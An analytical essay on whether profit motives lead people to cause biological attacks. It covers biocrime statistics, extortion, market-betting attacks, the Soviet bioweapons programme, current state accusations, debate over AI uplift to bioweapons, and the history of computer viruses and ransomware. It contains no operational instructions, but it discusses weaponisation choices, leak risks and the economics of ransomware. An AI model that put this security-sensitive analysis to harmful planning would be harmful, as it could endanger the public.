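One case is little evidence of how often people turn to biological agents for gain. The most useful count is in Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998), which he kept revising until early 2001. He researched 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century and confirmed 180 of them. He classes perpetrators with a political, religious or other ideological aim as terrorists, and those who want such things as money or personal revenge as criminals. The table sorts the confirmed cases by what the perpetrator wanted.

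| Aim | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder of particular people | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Mass murder | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Frightening people | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| Extortion | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Revenge | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Unknown | 9 | 7 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 |

Extortion accounts for 16 cases, about 9% of the total, and was the most common known aim among criminals after murder. These cases are weak evidence that biological crime is profitable, because 137 of the 180 cases were only threats or hoaxes, and Carus knew of just one extortionist who could have carried out the threat. Somebody used or tried to use an agent in only 21 of the confirmed cases, and terrorists were responsible for five of those.

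The murder row includes some killings for profit, because people also kill for inheritances. In one of the best-known cases, in 1933, an Indian landowner conspired with a doctor to infect his half-brother with plague and get control of the family estate. The half-brother died, and a court convicted both men. Plague can spread between people in its pneumonic form, so this was a murder for money with a potentially contagious agent. The case also illustrates why such murders don't lead to pandemics. The landowner wanted one death that looked natural, and an outbreak would have drawn attention to it.

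Carus's summary tables do not separate contagious agents from the rest, but most of the anonymous cases were anthrax hoaxes, and anthrax is not contagious. The contagious agents he mentions are tied to various motives. Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria, but investigators found no proof that he planned to use them. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor, allegedly infected colleagues and patients with typhoid because he was angry about his treatment as a trainee. Some people suspected that he was also creating cases for his own research on the disease, which would make him an earlier example of the career motive in the Ivins case.

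These counts of stated motives will tend to miss some of the people who acted for gain. Carus warns that someone may make political demands to hide a financial aim, and prosecutors considered the Islamist slogans in the anthrax letters a disguise.

### Extortion

An extortionist needs a victim who believes the threat, can pay, and expects that paying will end the danger. He also has to collect the money without being caught. Most of the biological extortionists in Carus's study threatened food or grocery companies. Such companies fit these conditions fairly well because they have money and a reputation to protect, and the threat concerns their own products.

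A contagious disease suits extortionists badly. Any single victim, even a large company, would bear only a small part of the loss from an epidemic and would have little reason to pay for everyone else's safety. A government could pay, but it would also try hard to find whoever sent the threat. Nor could the extortionist promise to stop an outbreak once it had begun, so he would lose his leverage if he released the pathogen.

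That last point is the best reason to expect extortion without a pandemic, but extortion could still lead to one in two ways. A victim who doubts the threat may demand proof, and the extortionist might release a little of the agent to provide it. He might also release some by accident while storing it. Both seem unlikely, since nearly all the extortionists in Carus's figures had nothing to release. A convincing lie is easier to produce than a weapon, and extortion with software, which a later section discusses, is easier still.

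### Betting on falling markets

On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, injuring a player, Marc Bartra, and a police officer. Letters at the scene claimed an Islamist motive, but prosecutors charged a 28-year-old electrician, Sergej W., who had bought options that would gain value if the club's shares fell.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose an option to sell at €5 costs €0.20. If the share drops to €3, the option is worth €2, ten times what the buyer paid. If the share stays above €5, the buyer loses the €0.20. Sergej W. took out a loan of tens of thousands of euros to buy his options, and prosecutors estimated that he could have made roughly half a million euros if the shares had collapsed. They moved very little. Investigators noticed the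 unusual trades and traced them to the internet connection of the team's hotel, where he had booked a room overlooking the site of the attack. In November 2018 a court in Dortmund convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He admitted making the bombs but denied that he had meant to kill anyone.

The court's verdict shows that at least one person has tried to kill strangers for a market profit. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a similar scheme is too uncertain and too visible to attract many criminals. Both problems fit the way his plan failed, but they did not deter him.

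For the scheme to work with a pandemic, the disease would have to spread, share prices would have to fall before the options expired, and the attacker would have to avoid both infection and arrest. COVID-19 shows how hard the timing would be. China reported the first cluster of cases at the end of December 2019, but the main US share index kept rising to a record high on 19 February 2020, then lost about a third of its value in five weeks. An option that expired in January would have paid nothing. Anyone who took the news from Wuhan seriously could also have made the same bet in February, as a legal and harmless substitute for an attack.

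The attacker's expected profit depends heavily on the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an attacker stakes $100,000 on options that would pay $5m after a crash. If the options are fairly priced, an innocent buyer breaks even on average, so the plot adds only its chance of success times $5m. A one-in-a-thousand chance adds $5,000. This attacker would need a 52% chance of success to break even if preparation and expected punishment cost $2.6m, as they did for the extortionist in the first section.

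But he can raise the stake, and with $1m on the same terms he would break even at about 5%, compared with 26% for the extortionist. His winnings aren't limited by a victim's wealth, because nobody has to agree to pay him. Of the four routes, this one could change most with better tools, because a wealthy attacker with a moderately reliable weapon could in theory expect a profit.

Large bets leave records, though. After 11 September 2001, US investigators traced suspicious purchases of put options on airline shares and found innocent explanations for them. They would look even harder after an outbreak that seemed deliberate. If everyone believed the outbreak was natural, investigators might not look at all, and the attacker's chance of punishment would be much lower than the 50% assumed here.

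### Selling the remedy

A company that makes a vaccine or drug gains when people fear the disease the product targets. To gain from carrying out an attack, it would need to have the product nearly ready, win approval and orders before its competitors, and keep the plot secret from its staff. Even then, it could easily lose the business to another company. VaxGen had a contract worth $877m and earned nothing from it. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007) describes newspaper claims that Emergent BioSolutions, which made the existing vaccine, used more than 50 lobbyists to get VaxGen's contract cancelled.

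Any firm that had a treatment ready for a disease nobody had seen before would also attract suspicion, and the anthrax investigators checked companies for this kind of profit motive. It also gets harder to keep the secret as more people know it.

A company can profit from the threat of an attack without a new one taking place. Yandell reports in *Selling an Anthrax Scare?* that Human Genome Sciences sold $334m of an anthrax antitoxin to a single customer, the US government. The memory of 2001 and the possibility of another attack were enough to make the sale. Richard Danzig, whose study of Aum appeared earlier, had encouraged the government to buy such drugs while earning money from the company, and critics saw a conflict of interest.

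The no-profit argument is most persuasive here, though for a different reason than its defenders usually give. Companies can make a great deal of money from a pandemic. Pfizer sold roughly $37bn of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, far more than anyone has earned from anthrax. But companies can earn that money by preparing for natural outbreaks, and an executive who deliberately started an outbreak would risk prison for revenue that a competitor might take.

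### Saving a career or a budget

A scientist who wants more money for his field needs only to make people afraid of the disease he studies. He does not need a product, a buyer or a ransom. The government funds the whole field, so he benefits without asking for anything, and his gain looks like luck. If Ivins sent the letters for this reason, the plan worked for several years.

But suspicion falls on the same few experts who stand to gain. Asked about the sender in December 2001, one anthrax specialist told a reporter, "We know this guy. One of us knows him." A microbiologist at another Army site could name only about a dozen researchers who might have had the necessary skill and equipment. Even so, the Department of Justice took more than six years to settle on Ivins. An insider might have thought the risk of being caught acceptable, particularly if he expected investigators to blame al-Qaeda.

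This route also requires very little harm. A former senior official at Ivins's institute, who suspected him, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted Ivins had meant to kill anybody and that Ivins probably did not realise spores would escape from the envelopes. The first letters advised their readers to take penicillin, which fits this view, but the later ones told the senators they were going to die.

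### Contagion and the Reedley laboratory

Someone who wants only a scare has good reason to avoid a contagious disease. The 22 known cases of anthrax were enough to change federal budgets, and an epidemic would have endangered the sender, his family and the colleagues whose respect he wanted. The Ivins case therefore weakens the no-profit argument much more when it is applied to small biological attacks than to pandemics. Mistakes remain a worry. If the former official is right, a man with decades of experience misjudged how far his own material would spread. A similar mistake in a demonstration with a contagious agent could cause an unintended pandemic.

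The extortionists Carus describes and the murders for inheritance support the argument, because the people who wanted money either bluffed or targeted a single victim. The Dortmund bombing counts against it, but only for an attacker who can make a contagious weapon work reasonably often. Sergej W. chose bombs, and even those didn't move the share price enough.

An illegal laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California, suggests a different connection between money and pathogens. In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside, officials found a business that dealt in medical test kits, with hundreds of laboratory mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious agents. Some labels named contagious diseases, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. The discovery became national news in 2023, when federal prosecutors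 charged the man who ran the business with selling misbranded tests and lying to regulators, but not with planning an attack. A congressional committee complained that federal health officials had declined to test the samples, so any account of what the containers held relies partly on the labels.

The Reedley case is consistent with the no-profit argument, since a business that apparently had access to dangerous agents seems to have used them, if at all, to make and sell tests. But it also suggests that a profit motive could lead to an outbreak even if deliberate release never paid anyone. Proper containment costs money, and a business that skimps on it keeps the savings while its neighbours bear most of the risk of an escape. This is the same externality as in the crime model, but without any wish to harm.

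## The Soviet programme and what states want from biological weapons

Governments have spent far more on biological weapons than any cult or criminal. The Soviet Union ran the largest programme known, and expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. One estimate puts the cost at $35bn, against $700m for the programme that the United States closed in 1969. The ratio of fifty to one is rough, because roubles are hard to convert into dollars and the Soviet programme lasted decades longer. Even so, the Soviet figure is several hundred times Aum's estimated spending on weapons, and nobody expected to earn any of the money back.

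### A weapons programme disguised as a drug industry

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. By 1970 Soviet biologists had fallen badly behind, because Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and for years people could lose their jobs for studying it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, told Soviet leaders that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapon, and they funded the field on that understanding. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe this and treat the years from 1972 as a second, much more ambitious phase.

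In 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it also researched weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which kept its own laboratories at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a parallel programme against crops and livestock. At its height in the 1980s the whole enterprise employed perhaps 60,000 people, about half of them at Biopreparat.

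Officials prepared two cover stories. They told outsiders that the institutes did civilian biology, and told many employees that they were working on defences against enemy germs. Only a minority knew that the aim was to make weapons.

Much of this came out through two senior insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, which gave him some reason to make the threat sound large, and historians have not been able to confirm all his claims.

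### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. Two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples, which indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The American biologist Matthew Meselson had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s, but he changed his mind after leading a team to the city in the early 1990s. The team mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on 2 April. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged as Russian president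 in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The generals chose to run a risk, and people in Sverdlovsk died as a result, though nobody meant to kill them. The neighbours of the Reedley warehouse might also have been harmed by a risk that others had chosen. The deaths in Sverdlovsk stopped because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person.

### What Soviet leaders hoped to gain

The Soviet military archives on the biological weapons programme remain closed, so outsiders have to infer the leaders' motives from memoirs, interviews and the weapons themselves. Deterrence explains the programme poorly, although it is the motive governments find easiest to admit. A weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and the Soviet Union worked hard to keep this one secret. It also already had a deterrent in its thousands of nuclear warheads, which the United States knew about.

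Fear that the Americans were cheating is a more convincing motive. The treaty had no inspection system, so neither side could check whether the other was complying. Alibek recalled that when he joined, a KGB officer told him that the treaty banned the work, and that the Americans had signed it too but were lying. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. If he is right, this attempt to waste Soviet money may have contributed to the Soviet weapons programme.

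This fear would justify vaccines, detectors and research on treatment more readily than an arsenal. A biological weapon allows retaliation but doesn't protect anyone from the other side's disease, and the Soviet Union could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Belief in American cheating probably made the programme easier to defend in Moscow, but it doesn't explain the programme's scale.

The Soviet Union also had plans for using its biological weapons. A disease that takes days to develop could weaken reserves, ports and airfields behind the front, though it would not stop an advancing tank. An attack on wheat or cattle could damage an enemy's economy, and the enemy might never be sure it was deliberate. These are ordinary strategic motives. A government with such plans would want to know roughly who would fall ill and when.

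### What the programme gave the people who worked in it

None of these motives involves selling anything. The Soviet state was the only possible customer for Biopreparat's weapons, and it paid for them with public funds, as it did for tanks and as states now do for hackers. The lack of a market is therefore no evidence about whether a government will build such weapons.

Soviet scientists at secret institutes, however, could expect better pay, imported equipment and access to foreign journals. New research towns, such as Koltsovo in Siberia, offered flats to young families who might otherwise have waited years for one. Promotion could come early, as it did for Alibek, who was a colonel in his thirties. For directors, a bigger programme meant more buildings, more staff and more influence in Moscow. Ovchinnikov used the promise of weapons to rebuild Soviet molecular biology.

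These rewards are a profit motive in the broad sense. In the crime model, a Soviet scientist received the benefit, B, as salary and housing, whether or not the weapon would have worked. The cost, C, was small because the state paid for the laboratory, and the chance of punishment, q, was close to zero because the state had ordered the crime. The net benefit was therefore positive even for an ordinary person with no wish to hurt anyone.

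Premise 1 of the no-profit argument, that capable people mostly want money, status or power, was probably true of Biopreparat's employees. The conclusion still failed, because they could get all three by preparing for an epidemic that might never happen. Pinker's argument relies on few people having both great skill and a wish to kill, but a government can assemble tens of thousands of people without needing any one of them to have both.

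Such incentives can also sustain a programme after its purpose has weakened. Igor Domaradsky, a microbiologist who helped direct the research, later complained that it had achieved little for the money. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American weapons sites and found them derelict or converted to other uses. By his account, his superiors wanted the delegation to report the opposite, because evidence of an American programme would have justified their own. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards.

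The end of Soviet funding created something closer to a commercial market, though for scientists rather than weapons. In 1998 the New York Times reported that Iranian visitors had offered former Soviet weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when many of their salaries had collapsed. Most of those approached refused, but several went. The United States, Japan and European governments had set up a centre in Moscow to pay such scientists for civilian research, on the theory that people who had joined a weapons programme to earn a living would leave it for other paid work. The buyer in the Iranian case was another state, so the demand for these scientists still began with a strategic motive.

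### Why the United States stopped

The United States had its own programme from 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, saying they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

His advisers had several reasons. Commanders did not trust biological weapons, because they act slowly and depend on the weather. The country already had a nuclear deterrent, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone attacked America with germs, he would reply with nuclear weapons. The decision also carried little political risk, because the public was angry about the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam and about the deaths of thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 after an army test of nerve agent.

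The United States also had a less reassuring reason for giving up biological weapons in 1969. Large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over wide areas, and a poor country that could not afford a nuclear arsenal might one day afford them. The United States therefore had an interest in persuading everyone that biological weapons were useless, even though American officials thought they might be quite effective in somebody else's hands. Sceptics who cite the 1969 decision as proof that these weapons have no military value overlook this.

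Olvera's objections about aim and secrecy are stronger if the disease is contagious, because it may spread to allies, occupying troops or the attacker's own cities. The agents in the American stockpile did not normally spread between people. Iraq, which filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, also relied on non-contagious agents, anthrax and botulinum toxin.

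Some analysts think the same reasoning still restrains governments. A 2024 assessment by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that biological weapons are so unwieldy and imprecise that states are unlikely to mount large attacks with them in the near term (quoted in Hiebert, *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*).

### Contagious agents in practice

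The Soviet Union worked on contagious agents anyway, including plague and smallpox. It had done more than most countries to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov proposed the global campaign in 1958, and his government donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Zhdanov later chaired the secret council that oversaw the new weapons research. Once the campaign succeeded and countries stopped vaccinating, fewer people were immune each year, which made smallpox more attractive as a weapon. Alibek claimed that the military kept tons of the virus.

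By his account, Soviet planners meant to attack targets behind the front with agents that do not spread between people, and kept smallpox and plague for distant targets, above all in the United States. So they took the objection about control seriously, but thought an ocean would remove much of the danger to their own side. They were also planning for a total war in which nuclear weapons might already have killed tens of millions of people on both sides. A government that would never risk an epidemic at home over a border dispute might accept that risk in such a war.

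Other states have made similar choices. The US State Department (2025) says China reportedly weaponised plague and cholera, along with anthrax and several toxins, in a programme that began in the 1950s. Japan went further and used contagious agents in war. In the early 1940s its army spread plague and cholera in China, causing outbreaks that killed many civilians. The 1942 attacks seem to have infected Japanese soldiers too, more than 10,000 of them according to one wartime account. This risk to the attacker's own troops is the military objection to contagious weapons, but it did not prevent their use.

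The record partly supports Rees and Pinker's shared view that governments will always be wary of releasing a pathogen. No state is known to have used a contagious agent on a large scale since 1945, though at least one apparently had the means. But governments still developed biological weapons despite being wary of using them, and a pathogen can leak from a laboratory long before anyone decides to attack.

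Something like this may have happened in 1971 at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. Ten people caught smallpox and three of them died. The first patient had been on a research ship that passed near an island where the army tested biological weapons, and a former Soviet general said decades later that a test had infected her. Some researchers think she caught the disease on shore. Health workers closed off the town and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in about two weeks, which ended the outbreak. They had a vaccine and a largely immune population, and they would have neither against a pathogen altered to escape existing vaccines.

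The risk of a leak also grows the longer a programme runs. If a contagious agent has a 1% chance of escaping each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape over 20 years is about 18%. Most escapes would probably die out or be contained. Still, if a state does not intend to start a pandemic, an accident may be the more likely way for it to cause one.

### Present-day accusations and denials

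The State Department reports to Congress on whether other countries are keeping to arms control treaties. Its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, names four countries under the biological weapons treaty, but its accusations against them differ.

| Country | US finding | What the government says |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Denies it, and accuses the US of military research in Ukraine |
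| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Denied having biological weapons in 2017; last filed a treaty declaration in 1990 |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research; some work raises concerns | Says its work is peaceful; has described some of it as defensive studies |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s and may not have eliminated it; toxin research raises concerns | Says it complies and never had an active programme |

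The accusation against Russia is the most serious because Russia inherited the Soviet programme. The US State Department says that Russia absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. It cites expensive renovations at the old virus centre in Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad) and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet work.

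In 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American officials said only that they could not conclude that Russia had met its duty to destroy or convert the old Soviet programme. By 2021 they were saying that Russia maintains an offensive programme, according to a passage quoted in a measure before the US Congress. They have not published the evidence for the change.

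Russia answers mainly with accusations of its own. In Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a deputy foreign minister complains that Washington and Kyiv have not answered questions about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Ukraine denies that the laboratories worked on weapons, and the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no evidence of a treaty violation there. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with effective verification in September 2026, according to Focus' *Лаврову померещился "бионапад" на РФ*, a Ukrainian report on his speech. The United States rejected a draft of such a protocol in 2001.

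China's denial is the most complete. According to the Arms Control Association, it says it has never had an active biological weapons programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) adds that the country has always supported the complete prohibition of weapons of mass destruction. The State Department also judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. That judgement concerns an ability that many countries with good laboratories would have, and does not report that anyone has used it.

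Outsiders cannot verify most of these claims because the evidence is secret, the treaty still has no inspectors, and defensive research can look much like offensive research. American intelligence was right to suspect a leak at Sverdlovsk when Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but in 2003 it was wrong about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories. The findings on Russia and North Korea deserve more weight than those on Iran and China, if only because the State Department states them more firmly. On Iran, it says it does not know whether the leadership has ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open.

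The four findings include no claim that a government wants to start a pandemic. The entry on North Korea lists sprayers and poison pens, which suggest assassination or sabotage.

### Lentzos on AI and existing expertise

If states and other large organisations already have skilled people, AI may matter more to them than to beginners. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, took this view in October 2026. According to Digi24, a Romanian news site relaying a Guardian article, she argues that AI could help trained researchers find genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. They would still need their existing expertise. Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek account of the same article, reports that she considers this use of AI the most serious concern today. She also says that, besides information, an attacker needs practical experience, materials,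 equipment, testing and a way to produce and spread the agent.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the Guardian that hands-on knowledge, of a kind that written instructions can't convey, was essential to state biological weapons programmes, and their history supports her. An institute with such knowledge can act on a good suggestion from an AI model, whereas Aum, which lacked it, might have been unable to. Anthropic's September 2026 report on researchers who tried to use Claude for work on dangerous viruses and toxins, which a later section examines, is at least consistent with her view.

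No direct reply to Lentzos seems to have appeared yet, but in the same article Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, argued that someone who intends harm and already has the materials and facilities would gain little from AI. If he is right, the organisations Lentzos worries about are dangerous with or without AI. His claim seems too strong as a general rule, because the Soviet Union had ample materials and facilities and, by Domaradsky's account, its scientists still struggled to get results.

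Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, is more worried about beginners. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he warned in October 2026 of "comparatively low sophistication actors" gaining capability if safeguards fail. He also mentioned entirely new pathogens, and said that neither danger had yet materialised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a similar fear in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, writing that AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. He added that experts might also be able to do more damage than before.

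The best experiment so far supports Lentzos's claim about beginners. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial in which 153 people with little biology experience attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with experts, so her claim that experts gain the most is still a reasonable guess.

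Neither Lentzos nor her critics say much about motive. Greater capability does not give a government a reason to want a pandemic. The military objections to contagious weapons still apply, though AI could weaken them if it made a disease easier to control or a vaccine for one's own side quicker to produce in secret. AI might also reduce the number of people a programme needs. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands, and two of them eventually told the West what it was doing. A government that could do the same work with a few hundred people would have fewer potential defectors.

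## Hackers with and without a profit motive

Very few people have had the skill to make a biological weapon, so the history of these weapons gives little evidence about what ordinary people would do with that skill, and computer crime gives more. In the early 1980s, only a few enthusiasts could write a program that damaged strangers' computers. Twenty years later, anyone with patience and an internet connection could learn. The no-profit argument predicts that people who gain such an ability will use it to make money and that very few will use it simply to destroy. This largely happened, but only after about fifteen years in which people wrote destructive programs that earned them nothing.

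### Viruses written for no gain

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other files, and a worm is one that spreads across a network. Skilled young men with little paid work wrote many of the early ones. Bulgaria was a centre of virus writing around 1990. Its schools had taught a generation to program on copies of Western computers, but few companies could hire them. The best known Bulgarian virus writer called himself Dark Avenger. Some of his viruses damaged data so slowly that the backups were also damaged by the time the owner noticed.

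Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taipei, wrote the CIH virus in 1998. He said he wanted to embarrass antivirus companies that exaggerated how well their products worked. On 26 April 1999 the virus overwrote the hard drives of hundreds of thousands of computers and left some unable to start. It caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Taiwanese prosecutors could not charge him at first because no victim had filed a complaint.

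The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 arrived as an e-mail attachment that looked like a love letter, overwrote files, and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It infected tens of millions of computers, and common estimates of the cost start at about $5bn, mostly for lost working time and repairs. Its author, Onel de Guzman, had dropped out of a computer college in Manila. He believed internet access was a human right and wanted to steal passwords so people who could not afford it could get online. He later told a journalist that he had first limited the worm to Manila and then removed the limit out of curiosity. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case because the country had no law against what he had done.

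By 2001 a virus writer hardly needed to know how to program. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, used a toolkit that an Argentine programmer had put online, and within a few hours he had made a worm disguised as a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. It reached at least several hundred thousand computers but did not destroy any data. De Wit turned himself in, and a court sentenced him to 150 hours of community service. People fear that AI will help amateur biologists in roughly the same way, by making up for skills they lack.

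None of these men appears to have wanted to kill anyone, and their motives seem to have been weak. But a student with a computer in 1999 gave up only a few weeks of spare time, expected almost no punishment and had a good chance of success. In the crime model, this puts the threshold for acting so low that curiosity, a grudge against antivirus companies or the admiration of other programmers was enough. Pinker is probably right that very few people intensely want to destroy, but much weaker wishes are enough when destruction is easy and safe for the person who causes it.

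These cases show that the lack of profit in an act is a poor reason to expect that nobody will do it. They do not refute premise 1 of the no-profit argument, because that premise includes status as well as money among the things people want.

### How hacking became a business

Criminals tried holding data to ransom before there was a practical way to collect the money. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed out about 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. After a while, the program on the disks hid the user's files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Hardly anyone seems to have paid, and the police soon found him.

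Virus writing became profitable mainly through junk e-mail. The Mydoom worm of January 2004 took over at least half a million computers, apparently so that spammers could send messages through them. It contained a note reading "I'm just doing my job, nothing personal, sorry", which led many people to think somebody had paid the author. Theft of bank passwords and card numbers followed. Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send without a bank, then solved the payment problem that had defeated Popp, and from about 2013 ransomware became a large business.

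The share of attacks that are purely destructive has clearly fallen a long way since the 1990s, though it is hard to say exactly how far because nobody counted attacks consistently then. Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes an annual study of data breaches, found a financial motive behind about 95% of those in its 2023 edition. That figure somewhat overstates the share of all attacks made for money, since an attack that only wipes computers may not count as a data breach. A falling share of destructive attacks also does not mean that vandals became rarer. If they released ten destructive viruses every year while the total number of attacks grew from fifteen to ten thousand, their share would fall from two-thirds to 0.1%.

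Still, students no longer cause the worst destruction. No e-mail worm has spread faster than Mydoom in the 22 years since, and governments have carried out most of the big data-wiping attacks. The first, in 2012, erased some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company, and American officials blamed it on Iran. One reason for the change is that hackers turned to paid crime instead. Countries also passed laws against malicious software, software companies fixed the easiest weaknesses, and a growing security industry gave talented young hackers a salary and an audience. The security industry's role matters for the no-profit argument because some people stopped destroying things when they found a legal way to get the same status. Talented biologists already have a similar outlet, and most of them have never shown any wish to cause an epidemic.

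### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Colonial's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attackers had reached the company's office network but not the pipeline's controls. Colonial shut the pipeline down because it feared the infection would spread. It paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4m, for a decryption tool that was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups.

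The pipeline was shut for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which made the shortage worse, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran out. The average American petrol price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014.

The FBI blamed DarkSide, a gang thought to operate from Russia or a neighbouring country. DarkSide used a model called ransomware-as-a-service, in which one group writes the software and runs the payment site while other criminals, called affiliates, break into victims' networks. DarkSide's developers took 10% to 25% of each ransom, with the percentage falling as the ransom grew. Elliptic, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, found that the gang and its affiliates had collected about $90m from 47 victims in roughly nine months, an average of $1.9m per victim.

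Three days after the attack, DarkSide said in a statement, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future "to avoid social consequences". The statement was probably sincere, because the national fuel shortage earned the gang nothing beyond the ransom and drew the White House into what had been a routine extortion.

The American response was quick by the standards of computer crime. Bitcoin payments appear in a public ledger, which FBI agents used to follow the ransom between accounts. On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, apparently the affiliate's share. They were worth only $2.3m by then because the price had fallen. DarkSide had already said that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. Two large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for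 ransomware, presumably because their owners did not want the attention. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. The two countries' cooperation on ransomware largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

### What a ransomware gang needs

A gang needs victims who have money and believe that paying will help. If L is what the victim would lose without its files and r is the chance that the gang keeps its word, a victim who cares only about money will pay a ransom R when

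R < rL

A company facing a $10m loss would pay up to $9m to a gang it thinks is 90% reliable, but only $1m to one it thinks is 10% reliable. Gangs therefore have a commercial reason to restore files and even to offer technical help. They also have a reason to keep victims in business, since a bankrupt company cannot pay. DarkSide claimed to study a target's accounts before setting a price. Criminals who depend on a functioning economy would similarly lose customers in a catastrophe that stops people working. This supports a stronger version of premise 2 than people usually state, in which a pandemic would earn a ransomware gang nothing and also reduce its existing income.

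The gang also needs a low chance of punishment, which usually requires a government that ignores its crimes. Russia does not extradite its own citizens, and for many years its police showed little interest in gangs that attacked only foreigners. Under this unspoken bargain, the gangs avoided Russian targets. DarkSide's software, for example, checked a computer's language settings and did not run if it found Russian or certain other languages of the former Soviet Union.

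The invented ransomware figures in the first section illustrate how much this protection is worth. With a 5% chance of punishment, the criminal's expected gain was $0.15m. At 12.5%, it would be zero, so the police could make the crime unprofitable by catching one offender in eight.

No government could make the same bargain over a contagious disease, because sheltering someone planning an outbreak would endanger its own population. The gangs' safety depends on software that can check a computer's language settings and spare some targets, and pathogens mostly lack a comparable feature.

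### Attacks on hospitals

DarkSide's rules for affiliates forbade attacks on hospitals, and in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, several other gangs promised to leave hospitals alone, but the promises did not last. *Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay on the effects of these attacks, reports that documents obtained by journalists and law enforcement show that large groups such as Trickbot deliberately targeted health care during the pandemic. In October 2021 the Hive gang left a ransom note on every server at a hospital in Franklin, Indiana, and demanded $3m within a few days, according to KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. The University of Minnesota reports that 44% of the 374 known ransomware attacks on American health providers from 2016 to 2021 disrupted care, and that the yearly number of attacks more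 than doubled over the period.

Hospitals make attractive targets because delay endangers patients, which raises L, but attacking them also draws police attention. The balance between these considerations can shift quickly. In December 2023 the FBI seized the website of ALPHV, which many analysts consider a successor to DarkSide, the gang that promised in 2021 to avoid social consequences. ALPHV's administrators responded by telling affiliates that they could now attack hospitals. Two months later an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system, and the company paid $22m.

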